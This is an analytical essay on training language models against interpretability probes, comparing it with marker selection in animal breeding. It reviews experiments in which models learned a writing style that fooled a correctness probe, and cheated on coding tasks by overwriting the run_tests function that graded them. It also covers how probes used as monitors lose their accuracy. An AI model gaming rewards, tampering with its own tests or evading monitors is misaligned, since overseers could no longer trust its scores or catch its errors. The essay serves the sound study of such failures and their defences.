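Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking from the same ingredients. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true goal under the starting policy, and hacking occurs if optimising it leaves the true goal worse off than before. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the cars behave roughly as human drivers do. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, then prove a limit on the damage:

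true gain ≥ r·G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

Here r is the correlation under the starting policy, G is the gain in the proxy, and χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. Both gains are in standard deviations under the starting policy. The subtracted term grows with the movement that the rise in the proxy doesn't account for.

In the four-type example with a weight of 4 on M alone, G is 0.6 and χ² is 0.36, so that part is zero. The formula guarantees a gain of 0.36 standard deviations, or 18 percentage points, which matches the actual gain. With an additional weight of 3 on q, it guarantees only that the behaviour will fall by no more than 0.24 standard deviations after one round, and the actual fall is 0.17. The guarantee is useful, but it requires knowing r, and it becomes very weak once a policy favours outputs that the starting model almost never produced.

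### Reward pressure and gradient pressure

All of this assumes that training changes only how often the model gives each answer. Whether that is realistic depends on how the developer uses the probe. If the probe score serves as a reward, the standard update in reinforcement learning is the policy gradient:

E[R(y) · ∇ log π(y)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the model's weights. For each sampled answer y, ∇ log π(y) is the change that most increases the probability of that answer, and the reward R(y) is a number that sets the size of the change. The same reward produces the same update whether it came from a probe, a person or a unit test. Because the formula contains no derivative of R, the update contains no information about how to alter the activations behind a given answer to raise its score.

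But if the probe reads the activations of the model in training, R itself depends on the weights. The full derivative of the average reward then has an extra term:

E[∇R(y)]

This term is the change in weights that would improve the score the probe gives the same answers. Reinforcement learning on a probe score leaves it out, but adding the score to the loss and differentiating through the probe includes it.

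Evolutionary biologists divide change in the same way. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies an equation by George Price to both natural selection and machine learning:

change in average = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

The covariance is the change due to some types becoming more common. The other part is the change Δz in each type's value z. If z is a marker, Δz is practically zero, because animals inherit variants unaltered, apart from rare mutations. If z is a probe reading, Δz is the change in the reading of the same text after the weights have changed. A probe term in the loss acts directly on Δz, which the theory of marker selection does not cover.

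*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* tried both kinds of pressure on one small model. In one version, the model learned to predict comments from a dataset, and the loss included the probe's estimate of how toxic the activations were. Because the comments were fixed, the model could lower this penalty only by changing its activations. In the other version, the probe was used only to rank texts. The starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and training raised the probability of the answer the probe scored least toxic relative to the one it scored most toxic.

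*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of training as reweighting. The researchers built a model that answered as "Alice" half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly if they were labelled A and refused if they were labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A and never rewarded either name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The name "Alice" spread the way a neutral marker does, because it occurred together with something that training favoured. The researchers built the mixture deliberately, so the experiment shows that training can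 work this way but not how often it does.

Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse a mixture of fixed components in which only the mixing weights can change. If component i has weight w_i and average reward r_i, and the average over the whole mixture is r̄, the policy gradient for its underlying parameter is

w_i(r_i − r̄)

Components with above-average reward grow and the rest shrink. But because of the extra factor w_i, when two components both have the maximum reward, the more common one grows faster. Their ratio therefore changes, whereas it stays constant in the formula for π_β.

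If the four types are four such components and training rewards only M, the wanted behaviour reaches about 98% by the time 99% of outputs have a good reading, well above the supposed ceiling of 80%. If bad behaviour had been more common than wanted behaviour among outputs with a good reading, the same effect would have favoured bad behaviour. The ceiling holds if each type consists of many different outputs that are all equally common, since none of them then has a head start. It also holds under the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory, an update rule that *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects to a variant of the policy gradient. That rule multiplies each probability by the exponential of its reward, just as the formula for π_β does. So the 80% figure describes the idealised optimum, and actual training could end above or below it.

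### Activations can shift anyway

Activations can change even when no gradient passes through the probe. The same weights produce a model's answers and its activations, so any update that makes an answer more likely will also alter the activations on other texts. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* trained one model only on the verdicts of a classifier that reads text. Probes fitted to the original model had an AUC of only 0.866 on the trained one, lower than after training on a probe. Since this training did not target the probes, the low AUC looks like a side effect.

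This is weak evidence, however, because the experiment had a single run and tested on 100 prompts, of which only about 11 drew a toxic answer after training. The AUC also came from the trained model's own answers, and the four-type example shows that an AUC can fall substantially on such answers even if no activation has changed.

A developer can tell these explanations apart by saving a set of texts from before training, running them through the trained model and applying the old probe. If training has only changed how often the model writes each kind of text, the readings on the saved texts will be the same as before. If the readings differ, training has changed the model's activations on those texts. Breeders have no test this clean, because they cannot give last generation's animals this generation's chromosomes.

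Goodfire ran its reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the answers written by the model in training. The same text then always gets the same score, so the reading cannot move (Δz is zero), and in this respect the probe behaves like a marker. The model can still learn to write text that the frozen copy misreads, which is the failure that the four types illustrate. The scores also don't measure what happens inside the trained model, because the probes don't run on it.

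Whether reward pressure is much safer than gradient pressure is an open question, and *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* lists it as one for further research. One commenter on that essay expects reward pressure to be worse, because a gradient through one probe may lead to a small change that fools only that probe, whereas a model that finds an evasion by trial and error may find one that works against many probes. The policy gradient formula doesn't settle this. It rules out a direct push on the probe's reading of a given text, but if the model reasons in words before it answers, training can favour any wording that happens to come with a good reading, and such wording could mislead other probes too.

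### Where the comparison fails

A marker's association with the causal locus decays, but the marker keeps its place on the chromosome and a laboratory reads it the same way in every generation. In a model, the direction in activation space that represents a feature can itself rotate. Suppose truthful and false answers lie two standard deviations apart along some direction, the noise is equal in all directions, and a probe measures exactly along that direction. Its AUC is then 0.92. If training rotates the direction by 60 degrees, the gap along the old probe halves and the AUC drops to 0.76. At 90 degrees the old probe does no better than chance, but a new probe would again reach 0.92 because the model still separates truthful from false answers equally well. The closest equivalent in breeding is a marker that has lost its LD with the causal locus, but the breeder would then need a different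 marker, and there might not be a good one nearby.

The rates of decay don't carry over either. Recombination happens at the same rate whichever markers the breeder uses, but a gradient that passes through a probe points in the direction that changes the probe's score fastest. For a linear probe, that direction is given by the probe's weights, so a very small change in the activations can have a large effect on the score. The losses of 3% to 23% of accuracy per generation in simulations, pigs and hens therefore can't be converted into losses per thousand training steps. The comparison is somewhat closer for reward pressure, but its side effects on activations have no fixed rate to look up, as there is for recombination.

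Breeders also work with a population of animals, each with its own genome, and selection alone cannot bring back a variant that the herd has lost. A model in training has a single set of weights, and the "population" is the range of answers those weights can produce. Training can make an answer extremely rare but hardly ever impossible, so in principle a later round can bring it back. In practice, a policy gradient works only on answers that the model samples, so an answer with a probability of one in a billion is effectively lost. Frank shows that the same mathematics covers both cases, because averages over a population become ordinary gradients as the population narrows to a point. But his equation divides change into parts without any assumption about what causes it. It cannot predict how an update on one answer will affect the activations on another, and that effect matters most for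 whether a probe keeps working.

Some people find these differences encouraging. They argue that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection, because developers decide what to reward and in which situations. They consider gradient descent a better tool than breeding, because a breeder has to wait for a useful combination of genes to turn up, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in response to every example. A language model can also represent ideas such as honesty or human welfare, which no dog's genome encodes, so training can connect the model's behaviour to those ideas.

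These are good reasons to think that training can instil a behaviour more precisely than breeding can, provided the training target is right. When the target is a probe score, however, training could use the same precision to change the score without changing the behaviour. How easily that happens probably depends on how much the model needs the feature. A forum post, *training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to*, argues that the danger grows with the model's ability to disguise the feature without impairing its own thinking, and with the strength of the pressure to keep it. A model that must keep track of what is true in order to lie well can't delete that information, but it may be able to store it where a particular probe doesn't detect it. Breeding theory has no term for the harm a model might do to its own thinking by disguising a feature, because a cow gains nothing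 from having readable markers.

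## When has training on a probe destroyed its value?

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a project for a Stanford course, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model on the score of a probe that had identified correct answers almost perfectly. After 100 steps, the probe scored nearly every answer close to the maximum, although most of them were wrong.

Their model solved Countdown puzzles, which give three or four whole numbers and a target. The model has to write an equation that uses each number exactly once and equals the target. For 97, 11 and 46 with a target of 62, a correct answer is 97 − 46 + 11. A short program checks each answer exactly and gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 if it finds no readable equation.

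Yeung and Ramaswamy used Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. They started from a version that someone else had fine-tuned on worked puzzles, and it solved 29% of new puzzles. They then trained it for 100 steps of reinforcement learning with the checker's score as the reward, which raised the share it solved to 55%. The versions before and after this training are the earlier and later checkpoints discussed below (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights).

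They fitted a linear probe to the later checkpoint's activations at the point between the model's reasoning and its answer. On held-out puzzles, the probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.98. A probe at the same point in the earlier checkpoint had an AUC of 0.90, so training on the checker's verdicts had made correctness easier to predict from the activations.

### Choosing among answers

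The probe was very useful for choosing among answers. When the model wrote 16 answers to each puzzle and Yeung and Ramaswamy kept the one with the highest probe score, accuracy rose 12.1 points, from 54.9% to 67.0%. They did about as well by drawing answers one at a time and stopping at the first with a score above 0.95, which took 6.3 answers on average. When the model answered only if the score reached 0.86, it answered about half the puzzles and got 98% of those right. In a model three times the size, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy by 8.6 points.

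Choosing among 16 answers also limits the harm the probe's errors can do. It makes any kind of output at most 16 times as common, so a type of wrong answer that the model writes once in 1,000 tries can make up at most 1.6% of the chosen answers, however highly the probe scores it. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the corresponding limit on the KL divergence from the original model, log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.84 for 16 answers. The model's weights also stay the same, so the next puzzle starts from the same distribution, whereas each training step builds on the last.

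### Rewarding the probe score alone

Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's score, an estimated probability that the answer is correct, as the only reward. They still had the checker mark the answers, but only for their records. Run A started from the later checkpoint, on which they had fitted the probe, and run B started from the earlier one.

| Step | Run A: probe score | Run A: checker score | Run B: probe score | Run B: checker score |
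|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The checker scores seem to include the 0.1 points given for each readable wrong answer, which makes the models look more accurate than they were. On new puzzles, the share of correct first answers fell from 55% to 24% in run A and from 29% to 7% in run B. Yeung and Ramaswamy's headline loss of 25 points for run A is the fall in the checker score, but accuracy fell by 31 points.

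Run A looked harmless for about 30 steps. The probe score started 0.12 below the checker score, and by step 20 the gap had shrunk to 0.02. It shrank only because the probe score rose while the checker score barely moved, but to anyone watching the gap alone, the probe would have seemed to be getting more accurate. By step 30 the checker score had started to fall, and by step 60 the two scores were 0.56 apart.

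Run B diverged immediately. The probe overrated the earlier checkpoint by 0.17 from the start, and that checkpoint got most puzzles wrong, so training probably had many high-scoring wrong answers to reinforce. Poor ranking of answers probably didn't cause the divergence, because probes carried over between the two checkpoints with an AUC of at least 0.95.

Both runs failed even though the probe's score was used only as a reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy blame the policy's "gradient access" to the probe, but they did not differentiate through it. Keeping gradients out of a probe is therefore not enough to make it safe to train on. However, they computed the score on a copy of the model that they kept updating to the latest checkpoint, whereas Goodfire ran its reward probes on a copy that never changed. The activations for a given text could therefore have shifted during training, and the results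 don't separate the effect of such shifts from the effect of the model writing different text.

Without the checker, a developer would have seen only a reward that climbed to 0.99. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this situation for a reward that simply accepts or rejects each output and never rejects a correct one. Let p be the share of outputs it accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of correct outputs is then p(1 − q), and it falls while the reward rises whenever

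p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

For example, if twice as many outputs are accepted but the correct share of them falls by more than half, there are fewer correct outputs than before. Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record (prompts, outputs, rewards and the model's own weights) would look the same whether or not any accepted outputs were wrong, so monitoring based on that record alone can't detect the failure. Their analysis applies only roughly to probe scores, which range between 0 and 1 and sometimes underrate correct answers, but run A's developer would have had the same problem.

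### The style that spread

To find out what the model had learned, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted how many of seven stock features its reasoning contained. These included phrases such as "let me" and "step by step", numbered steps, and verification words such as "perfect". The later checkpoint used 2.0 of them on average, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. After run B, the average was 4.3 and the correlation was 0.03. All 8,000 outputs they examined after run B had at least three of the features, compared with 15% of the later checkpoint's outputs.

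The arithmetic had not improved as much. Given 62, 58, 89 and 68 with a target of 25, run B's model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the probe had partly learned to detect style. Correct answers from the later checkpoint tended to follow orderly reasoning, so the probe could learn to predict correctness from signs of orderliness. The policy then learned to write in that style whether or not it had solved the puzzle.

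Probes can pick up style. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had language models write conclusions to logic problems, then tried to predict which were correct. For a model with four billion parameters, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the activations. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so wrong answers were often recognizable by their form.

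In the Countdown model, though, the probe probably relied only a little on style. A count with a correlation of 0.32 would have an AUC of only about 0.7 by itself, far below the probe's 0.98. Most of the probe's accuracy on ordinary outputs must have come from something else. The probe still failed after training, because raising the score some other way was easier than solving the puzzle.

It also strongly amplifies small differences in score. Yeung and Ramaswamy penalised movement away from the starting model with a coefficient of 0.001, which is a β of 1,000 in the formula for π_β. At the optimum for that β, the probability of an output relative to one that scores just 0.01 lower is exp(10), or about 22,000, times what it was in the starting model. A hundred steps of training stop well short of that optimum, but this much pressure could still make a rare type of high-scoring wrong answer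 more common, as in the earlier example with a fifth type of output.

### How far this resembles fixation

Like a fixed marker, a style that every output shares no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The probe score also came close to fixation. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.99 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.10, so the score's covariance with correctness must also be small, and little variation is left for further training on the score to use.

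But fixation alone would not have made the model worse. In the earlier example, fixing marker A doubled the frequency of the favourable variant and then progress stopped, whereas here accuracy fell far below where it began. Yeung and Ramaswamy's figures imply that about 67% of the later checkpoint's outputs with at least three stock features were correct, compared with 61% of all its outputs. If training had only made such outputs more common, accuracy would have risen slightly. In run B's model, 8% of the outputs with these features were correct. The same features now go with a much lower chance of being right, which is decoupling in the strict sense.

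This comparison is flawed because run B did not start from the later checkpoint, and its model never received that checkpoint's extra 100 steps of training on the checker. Those steps could account for some of the difference in style and accuracy. The earlier checkpoint would be a better baseline, but Yeung and Ramaswamy give no style counts for it. Reweighting the earlier checkpoint's outputs could explain an accuracy of 8% only if its answers in this style were already wrong more than nine times out of ten. That seems unlikely because it solved 29% of puzzles overall, but the figures don't rule it out.

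Run A did start from the later checkpoint, so it would give a cleaner comparison, but it has no style counts either. Yeung and Ramaswamy say its model learned to ramble, writing many answers to one puzzle. The rambling probably earned no reward, because the probe took its reading before the first answer. They also report that their training sampler cut off every output after its first answer.

The position of the probe may explain much of the lost accuracy. The probe read the model's activations before the model wrote its answer, and activations at any point depend only on the text so far. Two outputs with identical reasoning therefore earned the same reward even if one ended in the right equation and the other in a wrong one. The reward favoured reasoning that usually comes before a correct answer, but did not directly reward a correct answer. A run with a probe that reads the activations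 after the answer would show how much this mattered.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also suggest that the probe was vulnerable because it had no examples of correct answers without the style or of wrong answers with it. Their own counts don't support this. About 83% of the later checkpoint's correct outputs had fewer than three of the stock features, and 12.5% of its wrong outputs had three or more. Rewriting wrong solutions in the stock style and checking whether their probe scores rise would test the whole explanation more directly.

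It is also unclear how much of the signal was lost. The behaviour got much worse while the score improved, but Yeung and Ramaswamy report no AUC on the trained models, either for the old probe or for a new one fitted to those models. The old probe might still rank right answers above wrong ones within the narrow range of scores that remained.

The evidence comes from one small model, one task and one run from each starting point. Accuracy fell by far too much for sampling error to explain. But Yeung and Ramaswamy did not train the larger model on its probe, so they cannot say whether it would have failed in the same way.

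### Other rewards that failed alone

Other experiments have produced the same pattern with different signals. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on maths problems without using the correct answers. One version rewarded answers that agreed with the majority of the model's own answers. At first this worked as well as training on the correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tried five rewards based on the model's agreement or confidence, tuning the settings of each, and almost every setting failed eventually. The most stable lasted about 1,000 steps, so run A's 30 good steps don't show how long a signal will hold elsewhere.

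Those rewards also failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding average confidence per word led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. In extreme cases, according to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), a model trained on its own assessments gives the same answer to every problem, which closely resembles fixation in breeding.

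*VeriGate* (2026) reports a similar result for a separate model that scores each step of the reasoning. When that score was the only reward, the score rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. The review of earlier work in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* notes that models rewarded for avoiding a detector have learned to avoid it.

A probe can work as the sole reward, however. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to a frozen model, separate from the one being trained, that read each finished answer against a list of criteria. Training on this probe raised the average score for meeting those criteria from 0.23 to 0.64.

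### Multiplying by the checker's score

Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by changing the reward to

reward = probe score × checker score

When the reward is the checker's score multiplied by the probe's, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.1, because the checker gives it no more than that. Suppose the model learns a style that raises the probe score from 0.45 to 0.99. If the probe score alone is the reward, this adds 0.54 whether the answer is right or wrong. With the product, it still adds 0.54 for a right answer but at most 0.054 for a wrong one. A model whose wrong answers already score 0.99 on the probe can still raise its reward at least tenfold by solving the puzzle.

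The product leaves the probe's errors mostly harmless. It can give too little reward to a correct answer that the probe scores low, but it can hardly give too much to a wrong one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) finds that, for the same amount of error, a checker that wrongly accepts answers does more damage than one that wrongly rejects them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports a consistent result. Training a model on its own majority answers soon made it worse, but its performance stayed stable when the researchers masked the majority answers that were wrong.

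Like run B, the new run began from the earlier checkpoint. It lasted 100 steps, and the resulting model got 61.1% of first answers right, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on the checker alone in the same evaluation. If each puzzle counts as one observation, the difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.18). The experiment is good evidence that multiplying prevented the collapse, but weak evidence that the probe added anything to the checker. In another run, the probe picked the best four of every eight outputs and the checker rewarded those four. This run also avoided the collapse and reached 59.8% accuracy.

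Adding the two scores would have been less safe, because a wrong answer could still earn almost 1 from the probe. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) compared sums and products on a version of Countdown in which the model can cheat by editing the test that marks its answers. They combined the test's result with a learned score for how closely an output resembled a set of demonstrations. With a sum, the model could still gain reward by cheating. With a product, the reward dropped towards zero once the learned score detected the cheating, and only about 1% of outputs involved cheating. When they relied instead on a penalty for moving away from the starting model, more than 96% of outputs involved cheating, even at the strongest penalty they tried. In their case the test was faulty and the learned score corrected for it. They also kept retraining the learned score,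 which probably helped.

The size of the cap on rewards for wrong answers also seems to matter. *H²R* (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a reward for both the final answer and the quality of the reasoning. Accuracy was 45.7% when wrong answers earned nothing, 41.3% when they could earn a little and 39.1% when the two parts were simply added. Without the cap, about a third of wrong answers got high marks for reasoning. Yeung and Ramaswamy's reward of 0.1 for readable wrong answers leaves a small gap in the protection, because a correct answer with a probe score of 0.05 earns less than a wrong one with a score of 0.99.

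The bigger drawback is that the product requires the checker's verdict on every output, so the probe no longer saves any checking. Checking takes almost no work in Countdown, but for honesty or factual accuracy, the work it takes is a main reason to use a probe. Moya and colleagues suggest having the developer check only some of the accepted outputs and use those labels to correct each update. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

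The product reward may also fail to preserve the probe. Among correct answers, it still gives a higher reward to those with a higher probe score, so the stock style could spread until nearly every output has it. Yeung and Ramaswamy report neither style counts nor a probe AUC for this model. They showed that its accuracy held up, but not whether the probe could still have picked out its mistakes.

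## When has a probe survived being trained on?

The clearest case is Goodfire's experiment on false claims. Prasad and colleagues trained a model for 360 steps using probe scores as the reward. Afterwards, the model made fewer false claims and the probes still worked on its activations. But the reward covered a narrower behaviour than the main result suggests, and the main test of the probes could easily have missed partial damage to them.

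### Rewards for putting a mistake right

Gemma 3 12B wrote long answers to questions about subjects such as medicine, law and people's lives. One monitoring probe located the factual claims in each answer, and another estimated how likely each claim was to be false. When that estimate reached 0.7, the model had to reconsider the claim in a separate context and maintain, retract or correct it. A reward probe then scored the response. Prasad and colleagues had fitted one reward probe for retractions and one for corrections, using about 630,000 responses graded by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

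Training rewarded these responses and never the original answers. The 58% fall in hallucinations is for the whole system in use and has three parts. The trained model made fewer false claims initially, which accounts for 10 percentage points. Another 35 points came from leaving the retractions and corrections in the text, which led the model to make fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The remaining 13 points came from the false claims the responses fixed, minus the true claims they spoiled.

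More than half of the 58% reduction in hallucinations required no training. The original model hallucinated 31% less when it used the same monitoring probes and its own corrections were left in the text. The 58% also includes picking the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim, but without that step the reduction would be about 57%, judging by the paper's appendix. Training on the probes therefore raised the reduction from about 31% to 57%.

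The effect of training is clearer in the behaviour it rewarded. The original model properly retracted or corrected 17% of the false claims that the monitoring probes caught, compared with 52% for the trained model. Gemini graded these results as well as the examples used to fit the probes, so any systematic errors in its grading would affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

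The model learned to retract false claims before it learned to correct them. Retracting is easier because the model only has to identify the false claim and withdraw it, while a correction must also supply the truth. After 60 steps, proper retractions had risen from 13% to 50% of the caught claims, and proper corrections had fallen from 4% to 3%. Prasad and colleagues had anticipated this, so they gave retractions a smaller reward and subtracted a penalty that grew whenever retractions exceeded 40% of responses. By step 360, proper retractions were at 36% and proper corrections at 17%.

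When the monitoring probes wrongly flagged a claim, the original model stood by it 37% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. The fault was in the reward rule, which gave no reward for standing by a claim, even a true one, so a better probe would not have prevented this. The harm was small because there was only about one such false alarm per answer.

The same pipeline failed when the reward was a worse score. In an earlier version, Prasad and colleagues had Gemma grade its own responses in words and used those grades as the reward, and the model became more likely to hallucinate.

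### Testing the probes afterwards

The appendix gives enough detail to compare the monitoring probes before and after training across three runs. Each model generated its own answers, and the probes took that model's activations as input.

| Measure | Original model | After 360 steps |
|---|---|---|
| False claims per answer | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| Share of false claims caught | 62% | 61% |
| False alarms per answer | 1.19 | 1.26 |
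| Share of alarms that were right | 90% | 88% |

These probes hardly changed, and the small rise in false alarms is about what one would expect from the larger number of true claims. But when the corrections stayed in the text, the share of false claims caught fell from 62% to 56%. The monitoring probes were also never part of the reward, so they mainly show that training left the model's activations readable, and can't show how well a probe holds up when training rewards its score.

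Prasad and colleagues tested whether their reward probes transferred to the trained model. During training, the probes had read responses only on a frozen copy of the original model. Afterwards, the trained model wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the probes picked one using either the frozen copy's activations or the trained model's own. The main text describes one run, but the appendix has figures for three. On average, the chosen response properly retracted or corrected the claim 55.5% of the time with the frozen copy's activations and 55.3% with the trained model's.

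This is good evidence against a complete breakdown, but partial damage could have gone unnoticed. A single response from the trained model succeeded 52% of the time, so picking from 32 responses added only about 3 points. If the probes had lost half their ability to rank responses, the success rate might have dropped by only a point or two. On the original model, picking from 32 had raised success from 17% to 31%, although some of that gain came from a majority vote on whether to retract or correct. Selecting on a score should add less after training, because the model already favours responses that score well and there is less variation left to choose from.

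The test was also mild because the trained model stayed close to the original. Within factual claims, the KL divergence between the two averaged between 0.013 and 0.019 per token. That figure covers only the answers, however. The retractions and corrections must have changed much more, since their success rate tripled, but Prasad and colleagues don't report the divergence for those.

### Probes for toxicity

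Wehner and Fritz tested more directly whether a property stays readable after a model is trained on it. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, they had a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 with no safety training reply to toxic online comments. A text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or not. They then fitted linear probes, each on 500 replies, to predict those labels.

They then trained the model in the two ways described earlier. In preference training, they ranked the model's replies by toxicity, using the text classifier, one probe or the average of ten probes, and trained the model to prefer the least toxic replies to the most toxic. In prediction training, the model learned to predict toxic comments, with or without a probe penalty in the loss. Before training, 22% to 23% of its replies were toxic.

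In the table below, held-out probes are probes that Wehner and Fritz fitted to the original model but never used in training. New probes are ones they fitted to the trained model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes | Perplexity, toxic comments | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
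|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 | 41.8 | 37.2 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 | 41.4 | 37.0 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 41.4 | 36.9 |
| Prediction, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 33.3 | 34.2 |
| Prediction, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 | 33.4 | 33.9 |
| Prediction, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 | 33.6 | 34.0 |

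Surprisingly, in the preference results, new probes detected toxicity least well in the model trained on the classifier rather than on probes. Their AUC was 0.77 for that model, 0.93 after training on one probe and 0.99 after training on ten.

The classifier run works as a control because it used the same model, comments and training method as the probe runs, and differed only in the source of the ranking. It put no pressure on the probes, so if the AUC had fallen only in the probe runs, that pressure would have been the most likely cause. But the breeding equivalent of this control is a line selected on the measured trait. Wehner and Fritz did not run an equivalent of random mating, which would be training on randomly ordered pairs of replies.

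Their explanation is that preference training requires the model to tell preferred replies from rejected ones, so if a probe chose the pairs, training encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. This is possible, but they did not test it. The probe ranked all the replies before training, using the original model's activations, and the training objective contains only the probabilities of the two texts. Because the probe never scored new replies from the model during training, the model had little opportunity to learn evasion by trial and error.

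The size of the difference is also very uncertain. If the AUC for the classifier run was computed from only about 11 toxic replies, 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.09. Chance could easily explain the gap between 0.77 and 0.93, but is a less likely explanation for the gap between 0.77 and 0.99. The standard error also leaves out variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from a single run.

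The old probes also show that the new probes' AUC of 0.77 understates how readable toxicity was. The held-out old probes, which are linear like the new ones, had an AUC of 0.866 on the same model, so a linear probe can reach at least that. The new probes may have scored lower because they were trained on too few toxic replies.

A narrower range of replies could explain much of the drop. The classifier supplied both the training signal and the labels, so training on it removed the replies it scored as most toxic. The toxic replies that remained may have been borderline cases, which are hard for any probe to classify. In the earlier example, rotating a feature by 60 degrees lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.76. Halving the gap between toxic and harmless replies would lower it just as much. Wehner and Fritz did not run a fixed set of texts through the models before and after training, so their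 results can't distinguish a rotated feature from a narrower range of replies.

However, range alone doesn't explain the probe runs. Selecting on a score should reduce that score's accuracy more than the accuracy of other scores, but in the run with one probe, the training probe had a higher AUC than the held-out probes (0.977 against 0.938). This may be noise, because there were so few toxic replies.

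In prediction training, the probes remained accurate but barely reduced toxicity. The share of toxic replies was 38% without a penalty and 35% with one. Raising the penalty's weight by up to 1,000 times didn't reliably help. With ten probes, toxicity then ranged from 34% to 39%, depending on how Wehner and Fritz combined them. They report no AUC for those runs, which put the most pressure on the probes.

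Wehner and Fritz believe that prediction training lowered all the probe scores but left their order mostly intact. Such a shift would not show up in the AUC, but an alarm with a fixed threshold would miss many more toxic replies. Resetting the threshold could restore much of the alarm's accuracy.

### A penalty for cheating at code

In both of those experiments, no other reward favoured bad behaviour, except in the prediction training. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested probes in a setting where one did. Their December 2025 benchmark, *Steering RL Training*, trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on programming problems. A function called run_tests marked each solution, and the model could cheat by writing its own version of that function. It cheated or tried to in 0.09% of responses before training, and cheated in 79% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning with no safeguard.

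Wong and colleagues fitted a linear probe to examples of this cheating, and it had an AUC of 0.99 on the original model's activations. In three runs, they subtracted 3 points, as much as a correct solution earned, whenever the probe flagged a response. None of the models learned to cheat, and at most three of the roughly 51,000 responses in each run were successful cheats. When they instead discarded the flagged responses, one run in three failed. In that run, the probe's accuracy fell and it flagged more than half of the responses, so the few cheats that got through had a large influence on each update.

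The probe classified only 80% of responses correctly during the penalty runs. The models almost never cheated in those runs, so nearly all its errors must have been false alarms, and it flagged about one honest response in five. By the end, the models cheated too rarely to test whether the probe could still detect cheating. A breeder has the same difficulty testing a marker once its causal locus is fixed.

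Wong and colleagues later repeated the experiment with ten runs of 400 steps for most conditions. They fitted one probe to responses from three runs that had learned to cheat. The probe suppressed cheating when they repeated those three runs with the same order of training data, and also in seven runs with a new order. To check whether the activations had shifted, they used the probe to score each response on both the trained model and the original model. The scores did not shift in the repeated runs, but in the new runs they were lower on the trained model by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

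Another probe, fitted to general examples of deception, failed when used as a penalty, and the models learned to cheat in most runs. Its scores fell by an average of 0.24, less than in the successful runs with new data. This drop can't have started the cheating, because it came after cheating was already common. At first the models exploited mistakes that the probe had made all along.

Simple arithmetic explains a good deal of this. A correct solution earns 3 points, and code that runs earns 0.5. Let s be the share of honest attempts that succeed, c the share of cheats that the probe flags, f the share of honest attempts that it flags, and P the penalty. A cheat then earns 3.5 − cP on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − fP. Honesty pays better when

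(c − f) · P > 3 · (1 − s)

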